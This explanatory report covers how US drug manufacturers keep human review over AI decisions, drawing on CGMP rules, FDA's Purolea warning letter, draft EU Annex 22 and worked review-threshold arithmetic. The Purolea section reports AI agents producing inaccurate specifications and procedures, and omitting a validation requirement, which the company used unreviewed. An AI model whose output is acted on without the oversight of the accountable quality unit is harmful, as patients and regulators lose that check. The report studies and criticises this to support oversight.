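# Human Review and Shadow-Mode Testing of AI Decisions in FDA-Regulated Drug Manufacturing

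## How drug-making decisions are controlled and where AI enters

Drug manufacturers in the United States must follow written procedures and keep records showing that they did. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the governing rules, known as current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), which are mainly in Parts 210 and 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 210, eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacturing, Processing, Packing, or Holding of Drugs* (1978), establishes that the rules are a minimum. Part 211, eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), contains most of the detail.

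Part 211 gives each firm's quality control unit, which most people in the industry call the quality unit, the responsibility and authority to approve or reject materials, procedures and finished products. This includes products that another company makes for the firm under contract. The unit's last decision on a batch is batch release, which allows the batch to be distributed.

Manufacturers now use artificial intelligence (AI) in several of the decisions that lead up to release. A model may inspect vials on a filling line or sort the reports that staff write when something goes wrong. Manufacturers have two main ways to control such a model. With human-in-the-loop review, the AI provides input and a qualified person makes or approves the decision. In shadow mode, the manufacturer runs the AI on live cases and records its outputs, but still makes every decision through its existing process.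 It can then compare the AI's outputs with those decisions before letting the AI influence any of them.

### One batch, from weighing to release

Much of the control over a drug batch is in place before anyone weighs the ingredients. One person prepares and signs the master production record, which contains the recipe and instructions, and a second person independently checks and signs it. The quality unit approves the production procedures. Every lot of incoming material stays in quarantine until staff have tested or examined it and the quality unit has released it.

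Operators then weigh out the components. A second person examines each container to confirm that the quality unit released the material, the weight matches the batch record and the container is properly identified. When an operator adds a component to the batch, a second person verifies the addition. One person calculates the yield and another checks it. Staff also test samples of the in-process material, and the quality unit approves or rejects it at suitable points, such as the end of a significant phase.

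A deviation is a recorded departure from an approved procedure or an expected result, such as a filling machine stopping for longer than the procedure allows or a temperature reading drifting out of range. Under section 211.100, staff must record and justify any departure from the written procedures. Under section 211.192, they must also thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy and any failure of a batch or component to meet its specifications, even if the batch has already shipped. Investigators must check other batches that the same problem may have affected and record their conclusions and the follow-up.

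Neither section sorts deviations into grades of risk. Firms do that themselves, because a stuck label needs less effort than a breach of sterility. The grade usually determines how thorough the investigation is and who takes part. If someone gives a serious deviation a low grade, the thorough investigation that section 211.192 requires may never happen, and no later step is sure to catch the mistake.

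Before a batch is released, the laboratory must determine that it meets its final specifications, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient. A product sold as sterile must also be tested for sterility. The firm must reject a batch that fails. It may reprocess the material only with the quality unit's approval, and the reprocessed material must meet the specifications before it can be accepted.

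In the last step, the quality unit reviews all production and control records for the batch, including those for packaging and labelling, to determine whether staff followed the approved procedures. The batch stays in quarantine until the unit approves it, even if it has passed its laboratory tests.

Section 211.68 of Part 211 covers automation and long predates proposals to use machine learning in drug plants. It allows firms to use computers and other automated equipment that work satisfactorily, provided staff check the equipment routinely under a written program. Staff must also check inputs and outputs for accuracy, to a degree that depends on the system's complexity and reliability. For a few operations, including weighing, adding components and calculating yield, automated equipment can replace one of the two people normally required, as long as one person checks that it worked properly.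 The rule on cut labels is more permissive. A firm may have electronic equipment examine every label, but if a person inspects hand-applied labels by eye, a second person must verify the inspection.

The list in 211.68 does not include the quality unit's review before release, and nothing in that section lets equipment take over the unit's power to approve or reject. An AI model can help the unit's members read a record, but they must still make the approval decision themselves. FDA took a similar position in an April 2026 warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab. The trade outlet BioSpace reported that the company had used AI to create specifications and procedures.

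### What the AI systems put out

The term "AI in manufacturing" covers tools with little in common. In working out who decides, the useful facts about each tool are its output and the decision that output is used for.

| Kind of AI | What goes in | What comes out | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vial inspection | Camera images of each filled container | Accept or reject, often with a score | Whether the container stays in the batch |
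| Deviation classification | The text of an incident report | A proposed risk grade | How deeply to investigate |
| Batch-record checking | The completed batch record | A list of missing or inconsistent entries | The quality unit's review before release |
| Process prediction and control | Sensor readings from the equipment | A predicted quality value, or a new equipment setting | Whether and how to adjust the process |
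| Document drafting | Existing documents and a request | Draft text of a procedure, specification or report | Approval of the document |

These outputs differ widely in how soon they take effect. An inspection machine ejects a vial within moments, so nobody can approve each ejection first. A draft procedure has no effect until someone signs it. Process models span this range, because the same prediction can be shown to an operator to consider or sent directly to a valve.

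Real products can also fit more than one row. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari described a tool that both classified and drafted, built by his client, a European drug company. The tool read the description of an incident and asked the person reporting it a few questions. It then proposed a risk classification and content for the corrective and preventive action, the plan for fixing the problem and stopping it from coming back. The quality team approved each classification, which makes this a human-in-the-loop arrangement in the full sense, because a person looked at every output.

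The label "human-in-the-loop" can also describe a narrower review. Catalyx (2026), a vendor, announced on 30 November that it had validated a camera system for line clearance, the check between production runs that nothing from the previous product remains on the line. (Part 211 requires such an inspection in packaging areas immediately before use.) Fixed cameras photograph the same spots at every changeover, the AI compares each image with one of a properly cleared line, and operators review any differences. Catalyx calls this human-in-the-loop, and operators and quality teams keep the final decision, but the review it describes is of the anomalies that the AI flags. If the AI misses an old label, operators can catch the error only by also checking what the AI passed. The announcement is promotional, and Catalyx does not say whether the line at its customer, the contract manufacturer Viant,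 made drugs.

### How far manufacturers have got

AI has not yet spread far into regulated drug manufacturing, according to the most recent survey. CRB, a company that designs and builds biopharmaceutical plants, surveyed more than 400 research and manufacturing professionals for a report of October 2026. According to BioSpace, 1% of them said they use AI in most or all of their clinical or commercial manufacturing applications. Another 8% are scaling it for many regulated applications and 17% for a few, while the remaining 74% have not reached any of these stages. AI is much more common outside regulated production, with 56% of respondents applying it to administrative work and 45% to drug discovery.

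BioSpace reports that more than 90% of drug makers have yet to commit to scaling AI in regulated manufacturing, a figure that includes the 17%. Including that 17%, about a quarter of respondents have AI somewhere in regulated production or are bringing it in. Another 31% intend to use it within three years, 31% are considering it without a formal plan, and 12% have no plans. These three groups total 74%, so they appear to be the respondents who have not started. Most of the 31% with plans seem to have no funding for them yet.

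The figures call for some caution because the respondents are individuals, and several may work for the same company. BioSpace's account also does not distinguish models that draft reports from models that reject vials, a difference that matters more for human review than the total does.

CRB also asked about obstacles, and almost half of respondents named accuracy or quality as a major one. Insufficient validation standards came next, followed by unclear accountability and a lack of transparency and explainability. A better model would help with accuracy and quality, but it would do less to resolve firms' uncertainty about what evidence an inspector will accept and who should be responsible for a decision.

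### Which texts bind

The binding texts for a US manufacturer are the CGMP regulations and 21 CFR Part 11, which covers electronic records and signatures. Neither has rules specific to AI. All other texts that people cite in this area are advisory, proposed or foreign, and these differences matter when a firm documents why it designed a system as it did.

In its 2023 discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Manufacturing*, FDA asked industry questions and set no expectations. In January 2025 the agency issued draft guidance asking firms to show that an AI model is credible for one stated use. The guidance covers AI that produces information meant to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A tool that sorts deviations inside a plant, and whose output is never submitted to FDA, is a borderline case at best. It is unclear whether the guidance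 is still a draft. Participants in a June meeting with European regulators still spoke of "FDA draft guidance", according to notes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). This is weak evidence because they were discussing clinical development and did not name the document, so a firm should confirm the status with FDA before citing the text. Even final FDA guidance gives the agency's current thinking and does not bind manufacturers.

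FDA addressed its final software assurance guidance of September 2025 to makers of medical devices. Drug makers borrow its central idea, which is to test software most thoroughly where a failure would do the most harm. The method is sensible, but they cannot cite the guidance as FDA's position on drug manufacturing.

In January 2026, FDA and EMA jointly published guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development. Such principles create no duties. The two agencies are also working on a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms, which they expected to publish in the last quarter of 2026. Until the glossary is available, firms would benefit from defining terms such as human-in-the-loop in their own procedures, because Bhandari's client and Catalyx put that idea into practice so differently.

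The most detailed regulatory text on human review of AI in drug manufacturing is draft Annex 22, a proposed addition to the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice. The European Commission and PIC/S, a co-operation scheme of medicines inspectorates, held a consultation on it from July to October 2025. PIC/S's *Annex 22* is only six pages long, with sections on intended use, test data, explainability, confidence and operation, among others. It applies to AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

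Within that scope, according to IFPMA (2026), the international federation of drug manufacturers, the draft allows only static, deterministic models and excludes dynamic, probabilistic and generative ones, including large language models. A static model's parameters do not change during use, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. Manufacturers may still use generative AI in non-critical work if qualified people take responsibility for checking its outputs.

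That exclusion is the part of the draft most likely to change. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked to be allowed to use generative AI in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework (EMA, 2026). EMA had finished reviewing the comments on the annex by April, and Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* that one of the most significant themes was opposition to a categorical ban on particular technologies. EMA then called a workshop for 30 June and 1 July, with the first day open to experts and the second limited to the drafting group.

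The questions EMA sent out beforehand, which appear in its *Good manufacturing practice*, suggest that it was still undecided. It asked how reliably guardrails, the technical limits placed around a model, can prevent or catch fabricated data and wrong recommendations, and what human oversight a firm still needs once they are in place. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. This last question matters most because a yes would give Europe a list of decisions that generative AI may not be used for, however good the human reviewers are.

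Some think the outcome will make little practical difference. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, expects that the ban may be dropped, but argues that the draft's other requirements would still be hard to meet with a language model. For example, a firm would have to prove that its test data are independent of the training data, and nobody outside the developer knows what a commercial language model was trained on. This seems right about the current draft, but those requirements might change if EMA decided to allow language models, because the agency also asked its experts how adaptive models should be validated.

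In February EMA told industry that the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments and that it expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. By 16 June it had moved planned publication to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting of the European agencies' data steering group. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for giving the Commission a final text, which is compatible with publication in early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online.

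Once final, the annex will matter to US manufacturers that also supply the European market, because their plants have to meet the European guide. Other US manufacturers can borrow from its detailed expectations. Both groups must still defend their AI systems to FDA inspectors under rules that predate the technology, chiefly the sections of Part 211 on the quality unit, automated equipment and record review.

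### An invented example

In this invented example, a US drug manufacturer records 1,200 deviations a year. Of these, 120 are truly high-risk, meaning that a panel of experts with all the facts would grade them so. Qualified staff currently read and grade every report. The firm wants to add a text classifier that reads the same report and proposes a label of "high-risk" or "not high-risk". The classifier is static and does not generate text, so it is a type of model that draft Annex 22 permits.

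This invented firm averages 100 deviations a month, 10 of them high-risk. If the classifier labels a minor deviation "high-risk", investigators lose some hours. Labeling a high-risk deviation "not high-risk" is much more serious. If that label stands, a problem that could affect patients may get only a brief note in the file, and the batch may be released.

Overall accuracy would not show this. A program that labeled every report "not high-risk" would be right on 1,080 of 1,200 reports, or 90%, but it would miss all 120 of the deviations the firm most needs to find. The staff who grade the reports today also make mistakes, at a rate the invented firm has never measured, so their past grades cannot simply serve as the right answers for scoring the classifier.

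## Deciding which decisions need a person

Before a firm compares an AI model with the staff who do a job today, it has to know which decisions it cannot hand over to the model, however well the model performs. Much of the answer is in sections 211.22, 211.68, 211.100 and 211.192 of Part 211. In April 2026, FDA applied some of these sections to a company that had relied on AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks for a user. Lawyers still disagree about how broadly FDA's demands apply.

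### What the law reserves to people

Section 211.22 gives the quality unit the final decision on products. Paragraph (a) also gives it authority to review production records to make sure that they contain no errors, or that staff have fully investigated any errors that occurred. Paragraph (c) requires it to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, no matter who or what wrote the draft.

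Section 211.100 also requires the departments concerned to draft, review and approve written procedures for production and process control. The quality unit must then review and approve them. Every change to the procedures must go through the same steps. So if a firm wants an inspection model to eject vials without a person approving each ejection, the quality unit must still approve the procedure that allows it.

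FDA also interprets section 211.100 as requiring process validation, which means proving that a manufacturing process will reliably make acceptable product. The section does not contain the word "validation." FDA interprets section 211.110, which covers in-process controls, as requiring validation too.

Section 211.192 requires the quality unit to review batch records before a batch is released but does not specify how, so a model may search a record for missing entries.

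Section 211.68(c) is the provision that lets equipment replace one of two people in certain checks. FDA added it in 2008 and explained how broadly it meant the permission to apply in its replies to public comments (Federal Register, 2008). The provision was still in force on 17 August 2026, according to eCFR's *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*.

FDA said in 1995 that no automated system can completely substitute for human oversight and supervision. It repeated this position when some commenters argued that a validated system with real-time alarms should need no human check. But it agreed that the level, nature and frequency of checking would vary with the system, and it left manufacturers to decide what was suitable. When one commenter described biotech processes that add components continuously over long periods, FDA replied that it expected the firm to have a suitable system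 of human oversight, but did not expect anyone to witness each addition in person.

The permission only covers equipment doing the work while a person checks it. Commenters asked FDA to also let equipment check a person's work, such as a barcode scanner confirming that an operator has picked the right ingredient. They also asked FDA to let equipment both perform a step and check it. FDA refused both requests. It also declined to extend the permission to laboratory records, where a second person must still review the results even if a machine ran the test.

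An AI tool that watches an operator or reads a batch record can therefore add a check, but under FDA's interpretation it cannot replace the person whose check the rules require. The 2008 replies explain the regulation but are not part of it, and they concern equipment that followed explicit programs. A model trained on data is harder to predict, so a firm has little reason to expect FDA to ask for less human checking of it.

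### The Purolea letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products labeled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025. Its warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), described insects, filth and leaves in several areas and a loading door that exposed manufacturing to the outside when open. The company had released products without testing them for microbes. It had relied on its suppliers' certificates without establishing that their tests were reliable, and its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

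The agency gave AI its own heading in the letter. Purolea had told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. It had used them to create drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. Most other controls in a plant depend on these documents. If a specification is wrong, a batch can pass every test and still be unfit for use. Purolea had not reviewed the documents for accuracy and CGMP compliance, and FDA cited this as a violation of 211.22(c).

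Investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. The company replied that it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. Reviewing the agent's documents, which the company had also failed to do, would not have been enough to catch this omission, because someone at the company would have needed to know the requirement already to notice that it was missing.

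FDA did not object to using AI to help write documents. Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter, but if it resumed production and used AI for CGMP activities, such as developing procedures and specifications, an authorized person from its quality unit would have to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". FDA based this requirement on 211.22, 211.100 and section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a drug is adulterated if its manufacture does not conform to CGMP.

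Michael Davis, acting director of FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, later repeated the demand more broadly. He called AI a legitimate aid, but said that an expert from the manufacturer's quality unit must review, clear and authorize any output or recommendation from an AI agent "before it can be acted upon". He also said that FDA would treat over-reliance on AI as a CGMP violation. His statement, reported by the trade publication Inside Health Policy, appears in *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), an article by the law firm Epstein Becker Green in National Law Review.

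### How far "any output" reaches

Taken literally, Davis's words would require a member of the quality unit to approve each vial rejection proposed by an AI agent. FDA probably does not mean this, but neither the letter nor the quoted statement defines "AI agent" or exempts validated models.

Some law firms recommend broad human review. DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) says that a person should oversee, review and approve all AI-generated outputs, and that FDA regards failure to do so as a violation. Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* describes human oversight as "non-negotiable", but its wording is a little narrower. It calls for authorized staff to approve AI-generated compliance documents, procedures and recommendations, which arguably don't include vial rejections.

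Another lawyer, James Boiani of Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace that he considered this a traditional action over a quality unit's failure to oversee production, which FDA had seen many times before. He thought the difference was that the company had replaced people with software. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quoted Kalie Richardson of Hyman, Phelps & McNamara making a similar point. She thought the problem was that nobody had reviewed the documents, they were completely inaccurate, and nobody at the company knew enough to notice. She did not think FDA objected to drafting documents with AI.

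The narrow reading fits the regulations better, and a warning letter cannot change them. FDA addressed its condition to one company with no working quality system, and the examples it gave were procedures and specifications. Section 211.68(b) ties the degree and frequency of checks on a computer's output to the system's complexity and reliability, which would mean little if every output needed the same review. The packaging rules also let electronic equipment examine every label without a person approving each result.

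Davis's statement is the best evidence for the broad reading, because he was speaking about more than Purolea and referred to CGMP activities as well as documents. But he was warning against substituting AI for expert judgment, and a validated camera that measures fill height replaces little of that judgment.

The National Law Review article describes a practical problem with leaving the question open. If tools needed less review as their proven reliability rose, manufacturers would have a reason to build better ones. But without FDA's assurance that less review is acceptable for more reliable tools, quality staff have little incentive to cut back, because FDA could hold them responsible for a violation. Clearer rules may take a while. Vernessa Pollard, who chairs DLA Piper's FDA practice, told BioSpace she expected guidance on AI in manufacturing within one to two years.

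European regulators have proposed requiring more human review in some cases than in others. Pharmaceutical Online quotes two clauses of draft Annex 22 on models that give input to a human decision. Under clause 3.3, a firm that has tested the model less thoroughly must write the operator's responsibility into the description of intended use and monitor the operator's performance as it would for any manual process. Under clause 10.5, the firm may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well it has tested the model. Davis, by contrast, presented review of every output as the rule.

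Until FDA says more, the safest course is for a member of the quality unit to clear each document and judgment that Part 211 assigns to the unit. For repetitive outputs from a validated system, a firm can argue from 211.68(b) that the amount of checking should depend on the system's reliability, and it should write that argument down before an inspector asks for it. Deviation grades are hard to classify because they are repetitive but also help determine whether an error gets the full investigation that the quality unit must assure. A firm would therefore have a weaker case for letting "not high-risk" labels take effect unreviewed than for letting a camera reject vials.

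### Grading a use by influence and consequence

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance gives a method for judging how much evidence an AI model needs, which Drapeau summarizes as a seven-step assessment of whether the model is credible for a defined use. Most tools inside a plant are outside the guidance's scope or borderline, but the early steps work just as well for them.

A firm first writes down the question the model will help answer. It then defines the context of use, which covers what the model does, where and on what data, and what other evidence the decision-maker will have. "Deviation management" is too vague. In Drapeau's examples, a model might find and summarize closed deviations that resemble a new one, or it might name the new deviation's probable root cause. Both uses could involve the same model and records, but the second needs far more proof.

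The next step is to rate model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result would be if the decision were wrong. Together they give the model risk. A model may need little testing if either rating is very low, even if the other is high.

The table applies the method to the invented firm and its text classifier. The ratings are invented too.

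| How the invented firm uses the label | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A qualified person grades the report before seeing the label, then reconsiders if the two differ | Low | High | Medium |
| A qualified person sees the label with the report, then approves or changes it | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| "Not high-risk" takes effect without review | High | High | High |

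Decision consequence is high in every row because a dangerous deviation is equally dangerous whoever grades it. The invented firm can therefore reduce model risk only by reducing the model's influence, which means giving the decision-maker evidence that does not come from the model. Requiring a reviewer's signature does not by itself reduce that influence. If reviewers approve whatever label they see, a use that the firm has placed in the second row actually belongs in the third.

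Drug makers already have a framework for this kind of grading in ICH Q9(R1), the 2023 revision of the International Council for Harmonisation's guideline on quality risk management. Regulators and industry agree on technical standards through the council. The guideline defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and under it firms should match the effort and formality of their work to the risk. Decision consequence corresponds closely to severity. Model influence affects likelihood, because an influential model's mistakes are more likely to become the firm's mistakes. The firm has to test the model separately to find out how often it makes mistakes.

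Under the guideline, firms also consider detectability, which influence and consequence do not fully cover. EMA asked its experts about applying ICH Q9(R1) to high-risk areas where defects are hard to detect but could seriously affect patients. Deviation grading is one such area. A vial that wrongly passes inspection may still turn up in a later sample, but once someone closes a deviation as minor, there may be no reason to reopen the file. If two uses have the same influence and consequence, the one whose errors are harder to detect should get closer review.

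These ratings depend on judgment, and a team that wants to use a model can convince itself that a low score is justified. It helps to have someone outside the project rate the consequence before the team decides how the model will work.

### Five degrees of authority

After a firm grades a use, it can decide how much authority to give the model. The scale below is a working tool with no official status.

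| Degree of authority | What the output may cause without a person's approval | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow only | Nothing, and the people deciding do not see it | Make every decision as before |
| Advice | Nothing, though the people deciding may take it into account | Make every decision, with the output as one piece of evidence |
| Action after approval | Nothing until someone approves it | Approve, change or reject every output |
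| Action with review of exceptions | Whatever the procedure allows, except in cases that the review rule sends to a person | Decide the exceptions and check samples of the rest |
| Action within fixed limits | Any action inside limits that the firm has validated | Monitor the system and take over when it reaches a limit |

A firm that takes "any output" literally cannot let the AI act without a person's approval. Allowing it to do so also makes the rule for choosing which cases people review much more important. If that rule depends on a confidence score, for example, a badly chosen threshold could keep dangerous cases from reaching reviewers.

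Purolea's document drafting belongs at the "action after approval" degree of authority. Specifications and procedures have serious consequences, and 211.22(c) requires the quality unit to approve them however good the draft is. The drafting is also not urgent, so requiring approval has little downside beyond the reviewer's time. Purolea instead used the agents' work without adequate review. This gave the agents more authority than any of the five degrees allows, since even the highest requires limits and monitoring.

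The deviation tool built by Bhandari's client was at the same degree because the quality team approved each grade it assigned. That degree is right for the tool because the grade affects the depth of the investigation, and a wrong one is hard to detect later. But the tool had more influence than this arrangement suggests. Bhandari wrote in Pharmaceutical Online that the team at one site approved a run of medium and low grades because each looked plausible on its own, though some should have been high.

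Catalyx's line-clearance cameras are closer to action with review of exceptions, because Catalyx describes people reviewing only what the AI flags. If the line held medicines, a missed label could end up on the wrong drug. Part 211 provides some protection later by requiring staff to examine a sample of finished units for correct labeling, but the sample could miss a few stray labels. A drug maker could reasonably accept reviewing only exceptions after testing the cameras with leftover items placed on purpose. Without such evidence, operators should inspect the whole line themselves and treat the AI's findings as advice.

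The automated biotech processes that FDA discussed in the Federal Register operate within fixed limits. The equipment adds components over long periods, and nobody has to witness each addition. The firm can state the limits as quantities and measure whether the equipment stays within them, and it tests the material during production. These systems are conventional automation, so they show only that FDA can, in principle, accept equipment acting within such limits without a person witnessing each step. A learned model that changed equipment settings would need its own evidence, including evidence of how it behaves near the limits.

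The invented firm's classifier starts in shadow mode only. The firm would eventually like some "not high-risk" labels to take effect without review, but this would give the model a lot of influence over a high-consequence decision, and its errors would be hard to detect. This use is the hardest of these to justify, even though the software is simpler than Purolea's agents.

### Language models in critical uses

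Draft Annex 22 would make part of this choice for firms. It limits critical uses to static, deterministic models and excludes generative AI and large language models by name. The draft would therefore exclude a language model even if a firm froze it and configured it to answer identically every time. The draft does not use the word "agent," according to Drapeau, so a firm has to classify an agent by the model it runs on, and an agent that runs on a language model counts as generative.

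FDA's CGMP rules have no equivalent exclusion. The agency was willing to let Purolea use AI for procedures and specifications again, provided the quality unit cleared the results. If the draft becomes final unchanged, a plant that supplies both markets may therefore find that FDA would accept a use of AI with human clearance but European inspectors would not accept it at all.

The main argument for excluding these models is that they may change after testing. When a firm validates a system, it relies on the system staying close enough to the one it tested. Drapeau points out that the supplier of a hosted language model can change the model, its instructions or its safety filters on its own schedule, perhaps without the manufacturer noticing. He also doubts two of the usual safeguards, token probabilities and the model's own explanations. Token probabilities do not measure whether a statement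 is true, so a model can be fluent and wrong without any warning. When asked to explain an answer, a model produces more text, which may not describe how it reached the answer.

Human review only partly solves this. The reviewer sees a finished document and may be unable to tell which sentence the model invented. At Purolea, the people using the output did not know enough to judge it. Better-trained reviewers would catch more errors, but the errors would still be written in the same confident style as the rest of the document.

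Opponents of a categorical ban reply that drug makers have always controlled things that vary. A potency test that uses living cells does not give exactly the same result twice, and people's work varies too. Firms manage both by setting acceptance criteria, monitoring performance and making a named person responsible. On this view, regulators should ask whether the variation is small enough for the task. A categorical ban would also rule out narrow uses in which a firm could check each answer against a source.

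Drapeau expects the ban to matter less than the conditions around it, and he proposes testing the person and the system together. He bases this on the aseptic process simulation, in which operators run a sterile filling process with a growth medium in place of the drug. The result depends on both the equipment and the operators' technique. Similarly, he would qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for one task, and repeat the assessment if the person, version or task changed.

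This is a good proposal for tasks with a clear result, such as filling simulations, where microbes either grow in the medium or do not. A deviation grade has no such test, so the firm would first need experts to agree on the right answers for a set of cases, including some with planted errors. The comparison with human variability also has a weakness, because while one tired reviewer may misjudge a few reports, a model that misjudges one kind of report can repeat the mistake at every site that uses it, and even across firms that rely on the same supplier's model.

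The dispute therefore depends largely on whether firms can prove that their safeguards work. EMA asked its experts what evidence would be enough, suggesting validation data, stress tests and failure analyses. It also asked whether, for some critical uses, the effort could be so disproportionate that firms should not use generative AI.

EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics for 30 June to speakers from industry and professional bodies. EFPIA, the trade association for Europe's research-based drug companies, had three of them, including human oversight. Academics and regulators were also invited, but the arrangement probably gave more prominence to ways of permitting AI than to reasons for refusing it.

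Drapeau thinks EMA would not have held a two-day workshop on guardrails unless it was seriously reconsidering the exclusion, though he acknowledges that this is an inference. EMA has said only that it is considering the consultation results and expects the workshop to produce a report. It could keep the exclusion, replace it with conditions, or allow some critical uses and prohibit others.

Firms can reduce their exposure to the outcome by using static, deterministic models for critical classifications and limiting language models to non-critical drafting and retrieval, with a qualified person approving the language models' output. The hypothetical classifier already fits this arrangement. A language model that writes specifications probably does not, because specifications directly affect product quality even if the model only drafts them.

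## Setting the rule that sends cases to human review

A firm that lets any of a model's outputs take effect without a person's approval needs a written rule for which outputs a person must review first. The rule usually combines several triggers, which are conditions that send a case to a reviewer. Each of the usual triggers misses some kind of error, so the firm needs to know which errors it is relying on the others to catch.

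### Four triggers and their gaps

A severity trigger sends every case of a named type to a person, whatever label the model gave it. The hypothetical firm might name sterility breaches, suspected product mix-ups and failed specifications. Under clause 3.2 of draft Annex 22, firms should divide the model's expected inputs into subgroups where applicable, for example by site, equipment or the type and severity of a defect, so the list would fit naturally there.

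A rule that always sends certain categories of report to human review works only if reports are categorized correctly. If an operator files a badly seated vial stopper under "equipment adjustment," the report is no longer guaranteed a review. The list of categories also won't include a type of failure that nobody has seen before. A person or a fixed rule should assign the category, because if the model assigns it, the model's mistake can also keep the report from reaching a reviewer.

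A low-confidence trigger sends a case to human review when the model's confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely an output is to be correct, is low. It is good at finding borderline cases, but it misses errors with high scores, which reviewers most need to see.

An unfamiliar-input trigger sends a person any case that differs from the data the model learned from. It would have helped with the misgraded deviations at Bhandari's client, whose tool, according to Pharmaceutical Online, had learned from a sterile site but was grading reports from a packaging site. A check on the site name would have been enough. For sensor data, Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, suggest setting an acceptable range for each sensor by hand, or estimating statistically where the training data thin out. A text classifier could use similar checks, such as an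 unknown product code or a high share of words that never appeared in the training reports. (Measuring drift across all inputs is a separate job that comes after the system goes live.)

This trigger misses reports that look ordinary except for one decisive fact. For example, the hypothetical classifier may have learned from hundreds of reports about a stopped filling line, and a new report might differ from them only in a sentence saying that an operator reached over open vials to restart the line.

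The last trigger is a random sample of the cases that the other triggers don't select. Because it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what will go wrong, it can reveal errors that nobody foresaw. But a 10% sample has a nine-in-ten chance of missing any one dangerous deviation, and if five got past the other triggers in a year, it would have about a 59% chance of missing them all. The sample is mainly a way to estimate how often the rest of the rule fails. Software should draw it, since busy reviewers may pick the short reports.

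In their 2025 review, *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues also tie the form of human involvement to how critical the decision is and how confident the model is. They describe "supervisory mode," in which the AI recommends and people make the final decision, as common in deviation management. A rule that accepts some deviation labels without anyone reading them provides less human oversight than supervisory mode.

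### The "undecided" outcome in draft Annex 22

Section 9 of PIC/S's published draft has two clauses on confidence. Under clause 9.1, when a firm tests a model that predicts or classifies, the system should log the confidence score for each outcome where applicable. Under clause 9.2, the model should have an appropriate threshold so that it predicts only when suitable. If the score is very low, the firm should consider having the model flag the outcome as "undecided" instead of giving a potentially unreliable answer.

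The draft does not define "very low" or specify what happens to an undecided case. Bhandari reads clause 9.2 as the rule for which cases go to a person. That seems right for deviations, since someone has to grade them. Clause 9.1 covers only testing, but a firm that applies a threshold in daily work should log the scores there too, or it won't be able to show later why a case skipped review.

Taken literally, "very low" confidence is a poor trigger for a classifier with two labels. Its scores for the two labels add up to 1 and it picks the larger, so its confidence in its choice is never below 0.5. Language models may rarely report low confidence. In *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted peer review, models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and ratings of 1 and 2 together made up at most 0.2% of any model's answers. Human reviewers used the whole scale. A trigger set at "very low"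 might never fire with such a model.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of language models that mark students' short answers, also found that scores bunched near the top. It recommends basing the threshold on the scores a method actually produces rather than on an intuitive midpoint. A firm that does this avoids choosing a threshold that never sends anything to review, but it still has to decide how much review is enough.

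### What a review is worth

A simple cost rule gives a starting point. Let *p* be the chance that a case passed as low-risk is truly high-risk, *L* the loss if that happens, and *c* the cost of one review. If nobody reviews the case, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If someone does, the firm pays *c* and, assuming for now that the reviewer always notices the error, avoids the loss. Review is therefore worthwhile when

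*p* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / *L*.

Suppose a miss costs the invented firm $200,000, for a late investigation and a rejected batch, and a review costs $100 (both figures are invented). The threshold is then 100 / 200,000, or 0.0005, so the firm should review any case with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being high-risk. Real reviewers overlook some errors. If they catch only 80% of the errors they are shown, each review prevents less loss and the threshold rises to 0.000625, a small change compared with the uncertainty about *L*.

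*p* differs from the miss rate, which is the share of truly high-risk cases that are passed as acceptable. Suppose the invented classifier proposes 150 of the year's 1,200 deviations as high-risk and misses 12 of the 120 that truly are. Its miss rate is 10%. But the 12 missed cases are only about 1.1% of the 1,050 reports it did not propose as high-risk, so *p* averages about 0.011, more than 20 times the threshold of 0.0005. To meet the threshold, the classifier could miss only about one high-risk deviation every two years.

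Proving that it does so well is harder still. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no miss in *n* passed cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.0005, the firm needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.9995ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 6,000.

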